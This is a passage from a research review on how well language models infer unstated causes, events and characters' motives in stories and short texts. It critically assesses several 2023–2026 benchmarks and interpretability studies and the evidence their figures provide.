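An earlier study had a more favourable result. Sun, Chao and Li (2023), in *Event Causality Is Key to Computational Story Understanding*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 everyday five-sentence stories and asked which events caused which. In one, a man lies down for a nap, his cat jumps on his stomach and wakes him, he pets the cat, and the cat naps with him. The story doesn't say why the cat settles down. ChatGPT linked the cat's nap to the petting, as the human annotators had.

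ChatGPT, given six stories as worked examples, correctly judged 74.3% of the event pairs in a test called COPES, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier system, which had been trained for the task. On GLUCOSE, the collection of annotated everyday stories, its F1 was 0.61, about the same as the 0.62 of a smaller model trained on 590,000 examples.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the extracted causes were useful. They had ChatGPT rate the quality of machine-written stories, with and without its own causal diagram in the prompt. For five-sentence stories and no example ratings, the diagram raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.45 to 0.52, while adding only the word "causal" to the prompt raised it to 0.46. For longer stories, which averaged 20 sentences, the diagram raised the correlation from 0.20 to 0.28, but a simple measure of how predictable the text was to GPT-2, an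 older model, reached 0.30. In another test, a program matched the narration of a film summary to clips from the film. It aligned 40% of the footage correctly when it used ChatGPT's causal links to choose some of the earlier context, and 32.5% when it used only the most recent context.

These results are compatible with the failures that Yamin and colleagues found. Everyday stories mostly tell events in order and describe ordinary life, so a model that relies on order and common knowledge will usually be right. This reliance is a fault only when the text gives different information and the model ignores it. When a text leaves its causes out, a human reader has little else to go on either. The 2023 study can't show whether ChatGPT would have noticed an unusual cause.

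Models also differ from people in the unstated causes they infer. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) describes an open-ended test in which a story mentions a possible cause and later an effect, such as a sudden loud noise. People are more likely to name the earlier event as the cause if the verb presents it as still going on, as in "was stacking the plates" rather than "stacked the plates". The models showed the same tendency but named the earlier event substantially less often than people did, and larger models came closer to the human rate. One explanation the paper offers is that models lose track of the early event by the end of the story. The answer key is only what most people say, so a model that names another plausible cause hasn't necessarily misread the story.

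### "Because" as the mark of a cause

Social media posts are also short texts, but they are usually less tidy than stories written for experiments. *A Multi-Level Benchmark for Causal Language Understanding in Social Media Discourse* (Ding, Ping and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalTalk, a dataset of Reddit posts about the COVID-19 pandemic. Five annotators labelled 1,320 posts by hand and found 600 that made a causal claim, 357 explicitly and 243 implicitly. GPT-4o labelled another 8,800, which people then checked and corrected. The table shows the best model's score on each of the four tasks. The first three scores are for the hand-labelled posts, and the summary score is for GPT-4o's set. On GPT-4o's larger set, DeBERTa-v3 scored 0.04 to 0.07 higher on the first three tasks.

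| Task | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the post make a causal claim? | DeBERTa-v3 | F1 0.83 |
| Is the claim explicit or implicit? | DeBERTa-v3 | F1 0.69 |
| Which words name the cause and the effect? | DeBERTa-v3 | F1 0.81 (whole phrases) |
| Summarise the causal claim | Gemini 2.0 Flash | ROUGE-L 0.59, BERTScore 0.76 |

DeBERTa-v3 is a small classifier from 2021, not a large language model in the usual sense, and Ding and colleagues trained it on their own labels. Only the summaries test large models directly, and those scores compare Gemini's wording with summaries that GPT-4o mostly wrote. The check of GPT-4o's labels is more useful evidence on large models. GPT-4o was 90% accurate at judging whether a post made a causal claim, but only 70% accurate at judging whether the claim was explicit or implicit.

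Ding and colleagues found that the classifiers often missed causal claims that lacked a word such as "because". The classifiers also labelled implicit claims as explicit when the post contained something that looked like a connective. This second error comes partly from the annotators' instructions, which define a claim as explicit if a causal marker such as "because" or "therefore" signals it. A model that looks for these words is doing roughly what the task requires. The missed claims are better evidence of a weakness, because a reader should notice a cause even without a connective.

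CausalTalk's "implicit" label also covers some causal claims that the text states. One example is the claim that long isolation at home "eliminates cross-contamination". The sentence has no connective, but its verb states the causal effect. The scores therefore can't show how well a model infers causes that a post leaves unstated.

### What changes with reasoning models

The revised experiment by Yamin and colleagues includes GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 reasoning model, at a high reasoning setting. It did about as well on backward stories as on forward ones, and much better than the earlier models on stories that contradict common knowledge. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step had not produced either result. Training a model to reason at length may therefore help where prompting did not, although GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in many other ways.

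GPT-5 made a few mistakes on forward stories that some older models got entirely right, and the researchers take this as a sign of "actual reasoning" rather than a shortcut. That is weak evidence, since a model can make mistakes for many reasons. The equal scores on forward and backward stories are better evidence. The researchers tested GPT-5 only on the synthetic stories, so its accuracy on the CauseNet stories is unknown.

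Models still rely on stored knowledge in some tests. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2026), which tests whether models recognise incoherent stories, reports that reasoning models still have trouble. It finds models more sensitive to an event that doesn't fit the setting, such as a rainy day in the desert, than to a vegetarian character who orders a cheeseburger. This suggests that models give more weight to what is generally true than to what the story says about one character. However, vegetarians sometimes eat meat, so a reader might take the cheeseburger as a plot development rather than an inconsistency.

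The order of telling also still causes errors in some small models of 2026. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) asked models, including GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at medium reasoning, to work out how all the events in 360 narratives relate in time. The models failed most on flashbacks, where the narrative mentions the later event first. The test concerns time, not cause, but a model that puts two events in the wrong order is likely to get their causal relation wrong too. The prompt also listed the events, and 93% of the pairs appeared in the same order in the list and the narrative. The models may therefore have been following the list instead of the story, which the researchers could check by shuffling the list.

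## Filling gaps in short passages: models compared with human readers

The questions about causal chains named the events, so the models did not have to detect unaided that something was missing, as someone reading a real document must. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*. They had two models list everything a short passage implies, then asked people which inferences they accepted and what they would add. People accepted most of the inferences but added many of their own.

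### From a passage to a list of inferences

The models wrote each piece of information as a triplet of subject, relationship and object. One example in the prompt is a passage in which Jesse looks after Addison's pet and walks the dog. It implies (Addison, trusts, Jesse). The procedure has three stages:

1. **Extraction.** The model lists the people and things in the passage and the facts it states. A separate prompt, which leaves out those facts, asks for as many inferences as possible, including intentions, emotional reactions, personal qualities, and events that probably came before or after.
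2. **Checking.** The same model decides whether the passage supports each inference. If not, it gives a short reason and tries to correct the inference, and the correction goes through the same check.
3. **Ordering in time.** The model compares the remaining triplets in pairs and decides which came first, whether they overlap, or whether the passage leaves this open.

De Santis and colleagues used the procedure to test two 2024 models, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, on only 30 passages. Half came from SocialIQA, a test about social situations, and half from COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect with shorter, plainer sentences. After attention checks, they kept the answers of 205 university students for SocialIQA and 75 crowd workers for COPA.

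| | SocialIQA, Mistral | SocialIQA, GPT | COPA, Mistral | COPA, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's triplets per passage (median) | 9 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Triplets people added (median) | 13 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Model's triplets that at least half the readers removed | 3.3% | 4.8% | 14.1% | 5.8% |
| Additions that the model had considered and rejected | 9.6% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 5.9% |

The removal rates include stated facts, which are easy to get right. In a separate task, people labelled triplets as factual, deducible or wrong, so the inferences can be assessed separately. They accepted 93% of the inferences that Mistral kept on SocialIQA and 90% of those it kept on COPA. But they labelled about a quarter of the accepted SocialIQA inferences as factual, meaning they thought Mistral had only reworded the text.

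People often added earlier events, consequences and personal qualities. De Santis and colleagues conclude that the models' coverage is limited, but the comparison favours people because the counts seem to pool everyone who read a passage. That would be about 34 students for each SocialIQA passage, so 13 additions is less than one per student. A single run of a model will nearly always produce a shorter list than 34 people do. It would be fairer to compare one run with one reader, or 34 runs with 34 readers. The two models also differed a good deal, and 55% of Mistral's triplets on SocialIQA had no counterpart in GPT-4o mini's output.

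### Whether the models were too cautious

On SocialIQA, Mistral rejected 22.5% of the triplets that people labelled, while the people themselves rejected 7.0%. On COPA the figures were 14.8% and 10.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. De Santis and colleagues suggest that COPA's plainer sentences support less speculation, which makes people stricter. They also acknowledge that different groups of people judged the two sets, which could explain some of the change.

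Although people and models rejected triplets at similar rates, people accepted about four fifths of the triplets in both sets that Mistral had rejected. But in another part of the form, when they were told that Mistral had rejected a triplet and asked whether they agreed, on balance they agreed with the model on 9 of 12 SocialIQA triplets and all 12 COPA triplets. The model's decision may have swayed them, or an inference may look weaker once somebody has questioned it.

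The prompt also affects how cautious a model is. In one of its examples, someone phones a school to complain to the principal, and the prompt rejects the inference that the caller expects the principal to solve the problem. Many readers would accept that inference, so a model that follows the example will be stricter than they are.

The models also found no clear time order for about a third of the pairs, compared with 6.7% for people on SocialIQA and 0% on COPA. Some of this reflects inconsistency rather than caution, because the model received each pair in both orders and the program recorded no relation whenever the model's two answers conflicted.

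The procedure was not cautious enough with characters' claims, which it sometimes recorded as facts. In one passage, Robin knows that Kai badly wants her to like an outfit, so when Kai asks, Robin says that she loves it. The procedure recorded that Robin loves the outfit. People labelled this inference as wrong, because the passage reports only what Robin said and gives her a reason to say it even if it isn't true. Similarly, when a sales associate accused a girl of stealing, the procedure recorded that the girl steals. In preliminary tests, several models were only about 65% accurate at judging whether a passage presents such a claim as true.

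### Removing sentences from a text

Researchers can also create a gap by deleting part of a text, with the original sentences as an answer key. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, made 9,142 such gaps by removing one to three consecutive sentences from five-sentence stories, news articles, Wikipedia entries and captions that tell a story about a series of photos. Twenty open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters wrote replacements.

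GPT-4.1-mini, the model judge, rated each replacement from 1 to 5 on fluency, faithfulness to the context, fit with the text on both sides, narrative consistency and informativeness. The average rating was 3.80 with a moderately detailed prompt. Gemma-2-2B, one of the smallest models, had the highest average of any model, 4.02, with a shorter prompt.

The table compares these ratings with an average of five automatic scores for similarity to the original sentences. All figures are for the moderately detailed prompt.

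| Family | Parameters, billions | Similarity to original | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 / 9 / 27 | 0.337 / 0.358 / 0.360 | 3.99 / 3.86 / 3.79 |
| Llama 3 | 1 / 3 / 8 / 70 | 0.246 / 0.335 / 0.357 / 0.375 | 3.61 / 3.82 / 3.93 / 3.65 |
| Qwen, trained on DeepSeek R1's output | 1.5 / 7 / 14 / 32 | 0.313 / 0.331 / 0.369 / 0.375 | 3.29 / 3.67 / 3.88 / 3.76 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that model size does not reliably predict quality, and the ratings support this. But similarity to the original text rises with size in all three families. The differences are small, and the similarity scores, which are based largely on shared wording, may reflect style more than events. Still, the larger models may recover somewhat more of what the writer wrote. The judge's ratings would not reflect this, because its prompt contains only the story with the gap and the model's replacement.

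Telling the ten largest models to reason step by step raised their average rating by only 0.6%, to 3.82. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, 2026) likewise reports that such reasoning helps some models and tasks but not others. The models in the gap-filling test may also have had little space to reason. Hossain and colleagues limited the output to twice the length of the missing text and don't say whether that limit included the reasoning.

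Training a model to reason had a larger but inconsistent effect. A 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's output scored 3.86, compared with 3.65 for the ordinary version, but at 8 billion parameters the ordinary Llama did better.

These results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The paper appeared in September 2026, but its models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none was a frontier model even then. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so the comparison can't show how larger models with much more reasoning training would perform. The rating scale may also be too coarse to assess those models, since nearly two thirds of the replacements already averaged above 4.

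The ratings also lack a human baseline, because Hossain and colleagues don't report how well people would fill the gaps or how the judge would rate the original sentences.

### A plausible replacement and the true event

A replacement is plausible if the passage could have continued that way, and correct if it supplies the event that the writer had in mind. The judge's ratings measure plausibility at best. Hossain and colleagues print several highly rated replacements next to the original text, and three of them illustrate the difference:

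| Text around the gap | Original | Model's replacement | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erin loves football, then stops playing "with them" | His friends played too roughly and often hurt him | A serious injury made it impossible for him to go on playing | 5.0 |
| Census figures for Chester, Arkansas | 14.3% of households were people living alone | 28.6% of households were people living alone | 5.0 |
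| Chris washes a cast-iron pan with soap, and later gets no apology | Joe was furious with him for ruining the pan's seasoning | Joe scolded him because soap can ruin the seasoning | 4.6 |

Of the three replacements, only the one about the pan recovers the missing event, and it has the lowest rating. A reader who knows about cast-iron pans can recover that event by guessing why Chris thinks somebody owes him an apology.

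Nobody could infer from the two remaining sentences that Erin's friends tackled him too hard. But the word "them" shows that the missing text mentions other people, and suggests that they had something to do with his decision. The model's replacement mentions nobody else, so "them" refers to no one. The judge still gave the replacement full marks for fitting the text on both sides.

The passage doesn't include the exact figure for Chester, so a wrong number isn't a failure of inference. But the invented figure has people living alone in 28.6% of households, which contradicts the passage. The passage puts the share of non-family households at 25.7%, and the census counts people who live alone as non-family households, so their share can't be higher than that. The judge gave the invented figure 5 out of 5 for faithfulness.

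The judge is also instructed to penalise new facts that the surrounding text doesn't imply. This makes sense if the aim is to discourage invention, but the original sentences often contain such facts, so a model could lose points for correctly guessing that Erin's friends had tackled him.

Hossain and colleagues checked the judge against two experienced annotators, who rated 300 replacements. The annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.49 for narrative consistency to 0.72 for fit with the text on both sides. The judge's rank correlation averaged 0.60 with one annotator and 0.56 with the other. Hossain and colleagues describe the gap between this and the annotators' agreement with each other as small, but kappa and rank correlation are different measures and can't be compared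 directly. The annotators also used the same criteria as the judge, so their agreement is evidence about plausibility, not about whether the models recovered the missing events.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judged a sample of the replacements, Gemma-2-2B kept nearly the same lead over a model with 32 billion parameters, but two other models swapped places. Gemma's surprising lead therefore doesn't depend on one judge, though smaller differences between models may change with the judge.

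*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) uses the term "weak abduction" for building a plausible story from the facts without comparing it with rival explanations. A model can get full marks for Erin's injury with weak abduction alone.

Accepting only exact matches with the original would create the opposite problem, because it would reject sound answers that differ from the key. *GEAR* (2025) instead checks whether a hypothesis also agrees with observations withheld from the model. For Erin, the experimenters could hold back a later sentence in which he joins a gentler team. The explanation about rough friends would fit that sentence, but an injury that ended his playing would not.

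Experimenters could also keep only the gaps that most people fill with the same event. This rule would probably include the pan example and certainly exclude the census figure.

### Switching off the features associated with stories

A model could write plausible replacements without keeping track of the story, because certain sentences often follow others. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (October 2026), Liu, Joshi and colleagues looked inside the models for evidence that they track the story. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity into many thousands of components called features. For example, a feature may be active mainly when the text describes an emotion or when someone performs an action.

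Liu and colleagues looked for features associated with stories by having language models rate how story-like each of about 13,500 short passages was. The passages came from 18 genres, from fables to legal documents. They selected the features whose activity rose with the rating, 2,529 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,211 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then subtracted these features from the model's internal activity as it processed new text. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen features.

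Removing the features related to characters and their actions had a large effect on the models' writing. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about a cyclist who swerves to avoid a car and falls off. With these features removed, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and began to give instructions. Three of the researchers compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories without knowing which was which. In 78 pairs, they found the text written with these features removed less story-like than the one written with random features removed.

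The effect on inference was much smaller. CosmosQA contains multiple-choice questions about passages on everyday life, often about an unstated cause or consequence. In the story-ending test, the model chooses between two endings. OpenBookQA consists of science questions and served as a comparison without stories. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Model | Unchanged | Random features off | Story features off |
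|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | Gemma-2-2B | 42.6 | 39.2 | 36.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| Story endings (English) | Gemma-2-2B | 82.7 | 80.1 | 71.1 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 85.0 | 84.3 | 77.9 |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma-2-2B | 69.4 | 66.3 | 68.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 86.9 | 86.7 | 86.4 |

Switching off the story features hurt Llama's performance more than switching off random ones on both story tests, but not on the science questions, so the damage isn't just a general loss of ability. Llama still answered 79% of the CosmosQA questions correctly with these features off. Most of its ability to answer them evidently doesn't depend on the story features, either because other parts of the model produce the answers or because general knowledge is often enough.

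The comparison also doesn't establish what the features contribute. Liu and colleagues found that some of them respond to syntax and grammar, so switching them off may make any story harder to process, including the facts it states outright. Science questions can't rule this out because they contain no stories. A better control would be to test explicit and implicit content from the same passages. If accuracy fell equally on both, the features would matter for reading stories but not for inference in particular.

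Liu and colleagues give reasons for caution about their own results. They say it is circular to use tasks about narratives to test whether narrative features help a model make sense of events. The random features they used for comparison also weren't matched to the narrative features for position in the model or for how strongly they affect its activity. And when they instead switched off individual neurons and attention heads associated with stories, CosmosQA scores fell no further than when they switched off random ones.

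So these models have internal features that distinguish stories from other kinds of text, and they use them when they write. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* adds that models' internal activity reliably distinguishes coherent stories from incoherent ones, although the ratings the models give when asked do so poorly. Neither result shows that a model represents a story's particular events, especially unstated ones. A feature that is active whenever someone is doing something would be equally active whether Mara was buying the umbrella or returning it. To look for an implicit event, researchers could train a probe on a model's activity as it reads many short scenes of purchases and refunds that never use those words, then test whether the probe can distinguish the two.

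## Inferring motives that nobody states

A reader may work out that Mara returned the umbrella and still not know why. Motives are harder to check than events, because nobody else in the scene can see them and one person may have several at once. The better models of 2024 already did about as well as an individual person at picking an everyday motive from a list. Newer models did much worse when they had to detect, without being told, that a character didn't know an important fact.

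### One act, several motives

Take another invented scene:

> Tom was halfway through his drink when Nina arrived at the party. A minute later he put down the glass, found his coat and left.

Tom may have left to avoid Nina, to catch a train or because he was tired. Each explanation depends on something he wanted and something he believed. If he left because of Nina, he must have wanted to avoid her and known that she had arrived. If he had his back to the door and never saw her, his leaving needs a different explanation.

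Planning leads from wants and beliefs to an action, so researchers call the reverse step inverse planning. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind*, propose dividing the work. A language model suggests possible mental states and estimates how likely each would make the action, and a separate program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule:

P(motive | action) ∝ P(action | motive) × P(motive)

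The table applies the rule to Tom with made-up numbers. The second column shows how likely each motive for leaving seemed before anyone saw him go, and the third shows how likely he would be to leave in that minute if he had that motive.

| Motive | Before | Leaves in that minute | After | After, if he never saw Nina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Catching a train | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
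| Avoiding Nina | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0 |

Avoiding Nina is the most likely motive, but there is still a 43% chance that it's wrong. An answer key that accepts only this motive treats a moderately likely explanation as a fact. The last column shows that the inference depends heavily on what Tom knew, since a single fact about where he was looking rules this motive out.

### Picking everyday motives from a list

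*MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models on everyday motives. It has 200 scenarios, half based on invented character profiles and half on Amazon reviews and blog posts, where people often explain their actions. Language models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, turned this material into multiple-choice questions. One model wrote a question with one right answer and five wrong ones, and three reviewers checked its logic, answer and difficulty, for up to five rounds. Under the instructions, the scenario could not state the right answer and had to include irrelevant details that made the wrong answers tempting. Yong and colleagues then corrected every question by hand.

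Each scenario has three questions. The first describes what a character does and asks for the motive, the second gives the motive and asks what the character will do, and the third asks for both. In one motive question, the astrophysicist Emily Carter is about to give a keynote speech at a conference where expectations of speakers are high. She prepares late into the evening and seems unusually tense. The options are that she wants to impress her colleagues, fears her talk won't meet the audience's standards, hopes for funding, enjoys the challenge, wants to meet other scientists, or feels driven to advance knowledge. According to the answer key, she fears her talk won't meet the audience's standards.

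That is the best choice because no other option explains her tension. But Carter could easily have four or five of these motives at once, and the text nearly states the right one by mentioning both the high expectations and the anxiety.

Yong and colleagues tested 29 models and gave credit for a scenario only if a model answered all three questions correctly. The table shows this score in percent and each model's average on the individual questions across profiles, reviews and blog posts. Guessing would give about 17% on a single question.

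| Model | Motive | Behaviour | Both | All three right | Motive, step by step | All three, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 80.9 | 93.9 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.4 | 89.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 93.9 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7 | 91.0 | 90.1 | 76.3 | 92.4 | 73.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 | 50.6 | 84.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 71.3 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 31.4 | 65.9 | 26.3 |

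Yong and colleagues conclude that even the most advanced models fall short of human reasoning about motives, citing GPT-4o's score of 80.9%. Most of that shortfall comes from the scoring rule, which requires a model to answer all three questions correctly. GPT-4o was right 94.5% of the time on the motive question, and 91.7% and 92.9% of the time on the other two. If its errors were independent, it would get all three right about 81% of the time.

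Human performance isn't 100% either. Five annotators judged each question, and fewer than four of them agreed on 17.5% of the questions. Even if all five agreed on every other question, the average annotator matched the majority on at most about 93% of the full set. GPT-4o also averages 93% across the three question types. The comparison is rough because Yong and colleagues corrected some questions after the annotation, and people might do better on the final versions. The paper doesn't report a human score for getting all three questions about a scenario right, and the annotators saw only one question from each scenario.

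The models did worst on scenarios about love and belonging, one of the five levels in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Ten of the stronger models averaged 68% on these scenarios, compared with 70% on esteem and 77% to 79% on physical needs, safety and self-actualisation (the wish to fulfil one's potential). Yong and colleagues suggest that writers often leave emotional motives implicit, so training data contains fewer clear examples of them. People may also agree less about such motives. In one scenario, Harry, a lonely newcomer to a city, invites a bartender he has known for an hour to a wedding. He might want a friend, or just not want to arrive alone. Agreement figures for each level of need would help to tell these explanations apart, but Yong and colleagues give only overall figures.

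Yong and colleagues' most detailed example of an error by GPT-4o mostly tests prediction. Samantha, a country singer with close ties to her community, has been visiting barbecue restaurants across Texas, and the model must choose what she will do next and why. GPT-4o chose a charity concert, but the answer marked correct is that she will write a ballad about the experience. Yong and colleagues call GPT-4o's answer too idealistic because nothing in the text suggests that she wants to raise money. Writing a song does suit a singer better, but the text doesn't mention plans for a ballad either, and a person could choose the concert without misunderstanding her.

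Asking the models to reason step by step lowered most scores. Yong and colleagues think the reasoning led the models away from the intuitive answer that most people choose. It seems to have hurt predictions of behaviour more than inferences about motives. GPT-4o lost 2.9 points on behaviour and 2.4 on the combined questions, but only 0.7 on motives.

### When the evidence arrives gradually

A scenario of about a hundred words usually gives all the evidence for a motive at once, but in a longer story a later detail may change the best explanation. *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 stories told in pictures and text. In one story, Debbie sits alone at a formal dinner and reaches for a phone, and the answer key lists her motive as curiosity. Two pictures later, the phone shows a photograph of several people, and the listed motive changes to a wish to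 feel close to her family.

The example illustrates how new evidence can undo an abductive inference, but it doesn't quite require a model to revise one. The later question is about Debbie looking at the photograph, not about why she reached for the phone, so a model could answer it from the latest picture and a rough idea of the story.

The test allows more than one right motive for an action, unlike MotiveBench. Three annotators chose the right answers using an eight-level version of Maslow's needs and a finer list of 16 desires by the psychologist Steven Reiss. Three other graduate students took the test to provide a human baseline. The table shows percentage scores on the questions that describe each motive in terms of the story. An exact match requires choosing all the right motives and no others, while F1 gives partial credit.

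| | Needs, exact | Needs, F1 | Desires, exact | Desires, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.2 | 62.8 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.2 | 63.2 | 17.2 | 45.1 |
| o4-mini | 24.7 | 61.1 | 10.8 | 41.0 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 52.9 | 57.7 | 28.0 | 31.2 |
| People | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.9 | 72.9 |

People did far better than every model, and unlike the supposed gap in MotiveBench, this gap comes from giving people and models the same test. The human baseline is still narrow, because the test takers and the people who wrote the answer key were all computer science graduate students, who may have shared assumptions that other readers wouldn't.

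Part of the gap probably comes from models choosing too many motives. If the answer key has one motive and a model picks that one plus another, its F1 is 0.67 but it gets no credit for an exact match. Grok's scores on needs, 63% F1 and 31% exact match, fit this pattern. Phi-4, a much smaller model, has nearly equal scores on the two measures, which suggests that it usually picked only one motive. Chung and colleagues also found that most of the stronger models added wrong motives more often than they missed right ones, by almost three to one for Grok and Gemini. Mistral erred in the opposite direction in the gap-filling experiment, rejecting many social inferences that people accepted.

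Chung and colleagues attribute the extra motives to the models' failure to discard earlier clues as the story develops. If so, longer stories should be much harder, but length had little effect. Gemini's F1 was 52.8% for stories of up to five pictures, 54.5% for six to nine and 53.7% for ten or more. Most models' scores fell only on stories of more than about thirteen pictures.

No model in the study answered every question correctly for more than 0.8% of the stories. Without the equivalent human figure, this is weak evidence that models fail to follow characters' motives, because an average story has 16 questions. People got 68% of the questions exactly right, and at that rate they would answer all 16 correctly for only about 0.2% of such stories if their errors were independent. The real human figure would be higher, because errors cluster and some stories have fewer questions.

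Chung and colleagues also tested the models on text alone, replacing the pictures with fuller captions. These results are more useful for documents without pictures. Grok's F1 across all the tasks fell only from 55.0% to 54.0%, so most of its inferences didn't depend on the pictures. Gemini's F1 fell from 53.7% to 49.2% and its exact matches from 35.7% to 13.6%, which again may mean that it added more motives when its confidence was lower.

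The models did best on motives that a single moment can reveal, such as hunger, safety and romance, with F1 scores of about 50% to 60%. They scored about 20% to 30% on status, independence and self-actualisation. A picture of someone eating is good evidence of hunger, but a reader usually needs several scenes to tell that a character cares about status.

### Learning a motive from repeated choices

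Economic games can test whether a model has inferred a person's motive, because the motive should help predict what that person does next. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used two games that psychologists had already tried on people.

In the Social Prediction Game, the participant watches a player choose whether to cooperate with a series of opponents and predicts each choice. The payoffs change every round, so the same motive can lead to opposite choices. Here are two possible rounds, with the player's payoffs:

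| Round | Player's choice | Opponent cooperates | Opponent doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperate | 10 | 8 |
| A | Don't cooperate | 12 | 5 |
| B | Cooperate | 10 | 2 |
| B | Don't cooperate | 8 | 5 |

A greedy player goes for the largest possible payoff, so they cooperate in round B but not in round A. A cautious player avoids the worst payoff and does the reverse. Both cooperate once, so counting how often a player cooperates cannot distinguish the two motives.

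The Inspection Game then puts the same player in a new situation. The player is now an employee, and the participant is an employer who can pay to check whether the player is working. A greedy employee will shirk, while a cautious one will work. In the original experiment, people who had watched both kinds of player offered about $20 to inspect the greedy one and $15 for the cautious one. Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction* quotes the senior author, who calls motives such as greed "stable over time", which is why they are worth learning.

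Shrestha and colleagues found that the best models predicted players' choices about as accurately as people do, but didn't improve over the rounds. In the Inspection Game, the models failed to recognise a player's motive or to use what they had already seen of that player. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the necessary reasoning.

The near-human accuracy is weak evidence that models can infer a player's motive. In the original game, a greedy and a cautious player make the same choice in half of the rounds. Someone who assumes that everybody is greedy would predict all of the greedy player's choices and half of the cautious player's, for an average of 75%. People averaged 72% on these two players. If Shrestha and colleagues used the same players, a model that always predicts the greedy choice could match people without learning anything about the individual, and its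 accuracy would stay flat, as it did in their study. The failure to carry a motive over to the second game is better evidence, because a fixed assumption can't distinguish one employee from another.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports that, in a different experiment with the Inspection Game, models earned higher payoffs when told to predict the other player's choice before making their own. This suggests that models may have some ability to reason about another player that they don't use unless prompted. However, a model could predict moves by following patterns in the opponent's play, without identifying a motive.

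### Losing track of who knows what

Tom can't be avoiding Nina if he doesn't know she's there. A model that treats every character as knowing everything in the text will get motives wrong, even if it is good at inferring what people want. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tasks that test for this error.

In one story from the first task, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, in a park. Rufus stops deep in the bushes beside a badly injured person. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The question is whether Mark will look for Rufus or call an ambulance. The correct answer is that he will look for Rufus, because he doesn't know about the injured person. The task has 500 such questions, with stories averaging 93 words.

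The second task uses 1,000 longer stories, half of which contain a plot hole where a character acts on knowledge they couldn't have. The model has to label each story as consistent or inconsistent and, if it's inconsistent, identify the sentences that contain the error. The table's last column shows how much the words the model marked overlap with the actual error in the flawed stories, where 1 is a perfect match.

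| | Next action | Is the story consistent? | Locating the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |

The human scores come from only two people, who answered 50 questions per task. That is enough to show that Claude's 23-point deficit on the next-action questions is real, but the eight-point lead on the consistency judgements could be chance. The models also had different biases on the consistency task. GPT-5.4 recognised 93% of the sound stories but only 27% of the flawed ones, while Gemini caught 86% of the flawed stories but also marked most of the sound ones as flawed.

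Longer reasoning made almost no difference. GPT-5 scored 0.57 on next actions with low reasoning effort and 0.58 with high. Accuracy rose much more when Yang and colleagues told the models to pay attention to what each character knows, by an average of 14.8 points on next actions and 12.6 on consistency. With this instruction, the best model reached 85% on next actions, still below the 92% that people scored without it.

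The improvement seems to show that models partly understand how actions depend on knowledge but often fail to apply that understanding. Yang and colleagues conclude instead that models don't understand the principle, but the instruction adds no facts to the story, and a model with no grasp of the principle could hardly benefit from it. Another comparison supports the first reading, because GPT-5.4 had less trouble finding the right passages than knowing what to check them for. When the researchers highlighted both the error and the passage with the secret information, its overlap score rose only from 0.12 to 0.30. When they also told it to check what the character could know, the score doubled to 0.61.

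This matters for inferring motives, although neither task tests this. A model that wrongly assumes Mark knows about the injured person could attribute his calling the dog to indifference. In real letters, the same mistake could lead a model to conclude that someone ignored a warning they never received.

GPT-5.4 is among the newest models in these motive and knowledge tests, and nobody appears to have published results for a model released in the second half of 2026. The gap in predicting next actions may have narrowed since.

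### Writing down each character's beliefs

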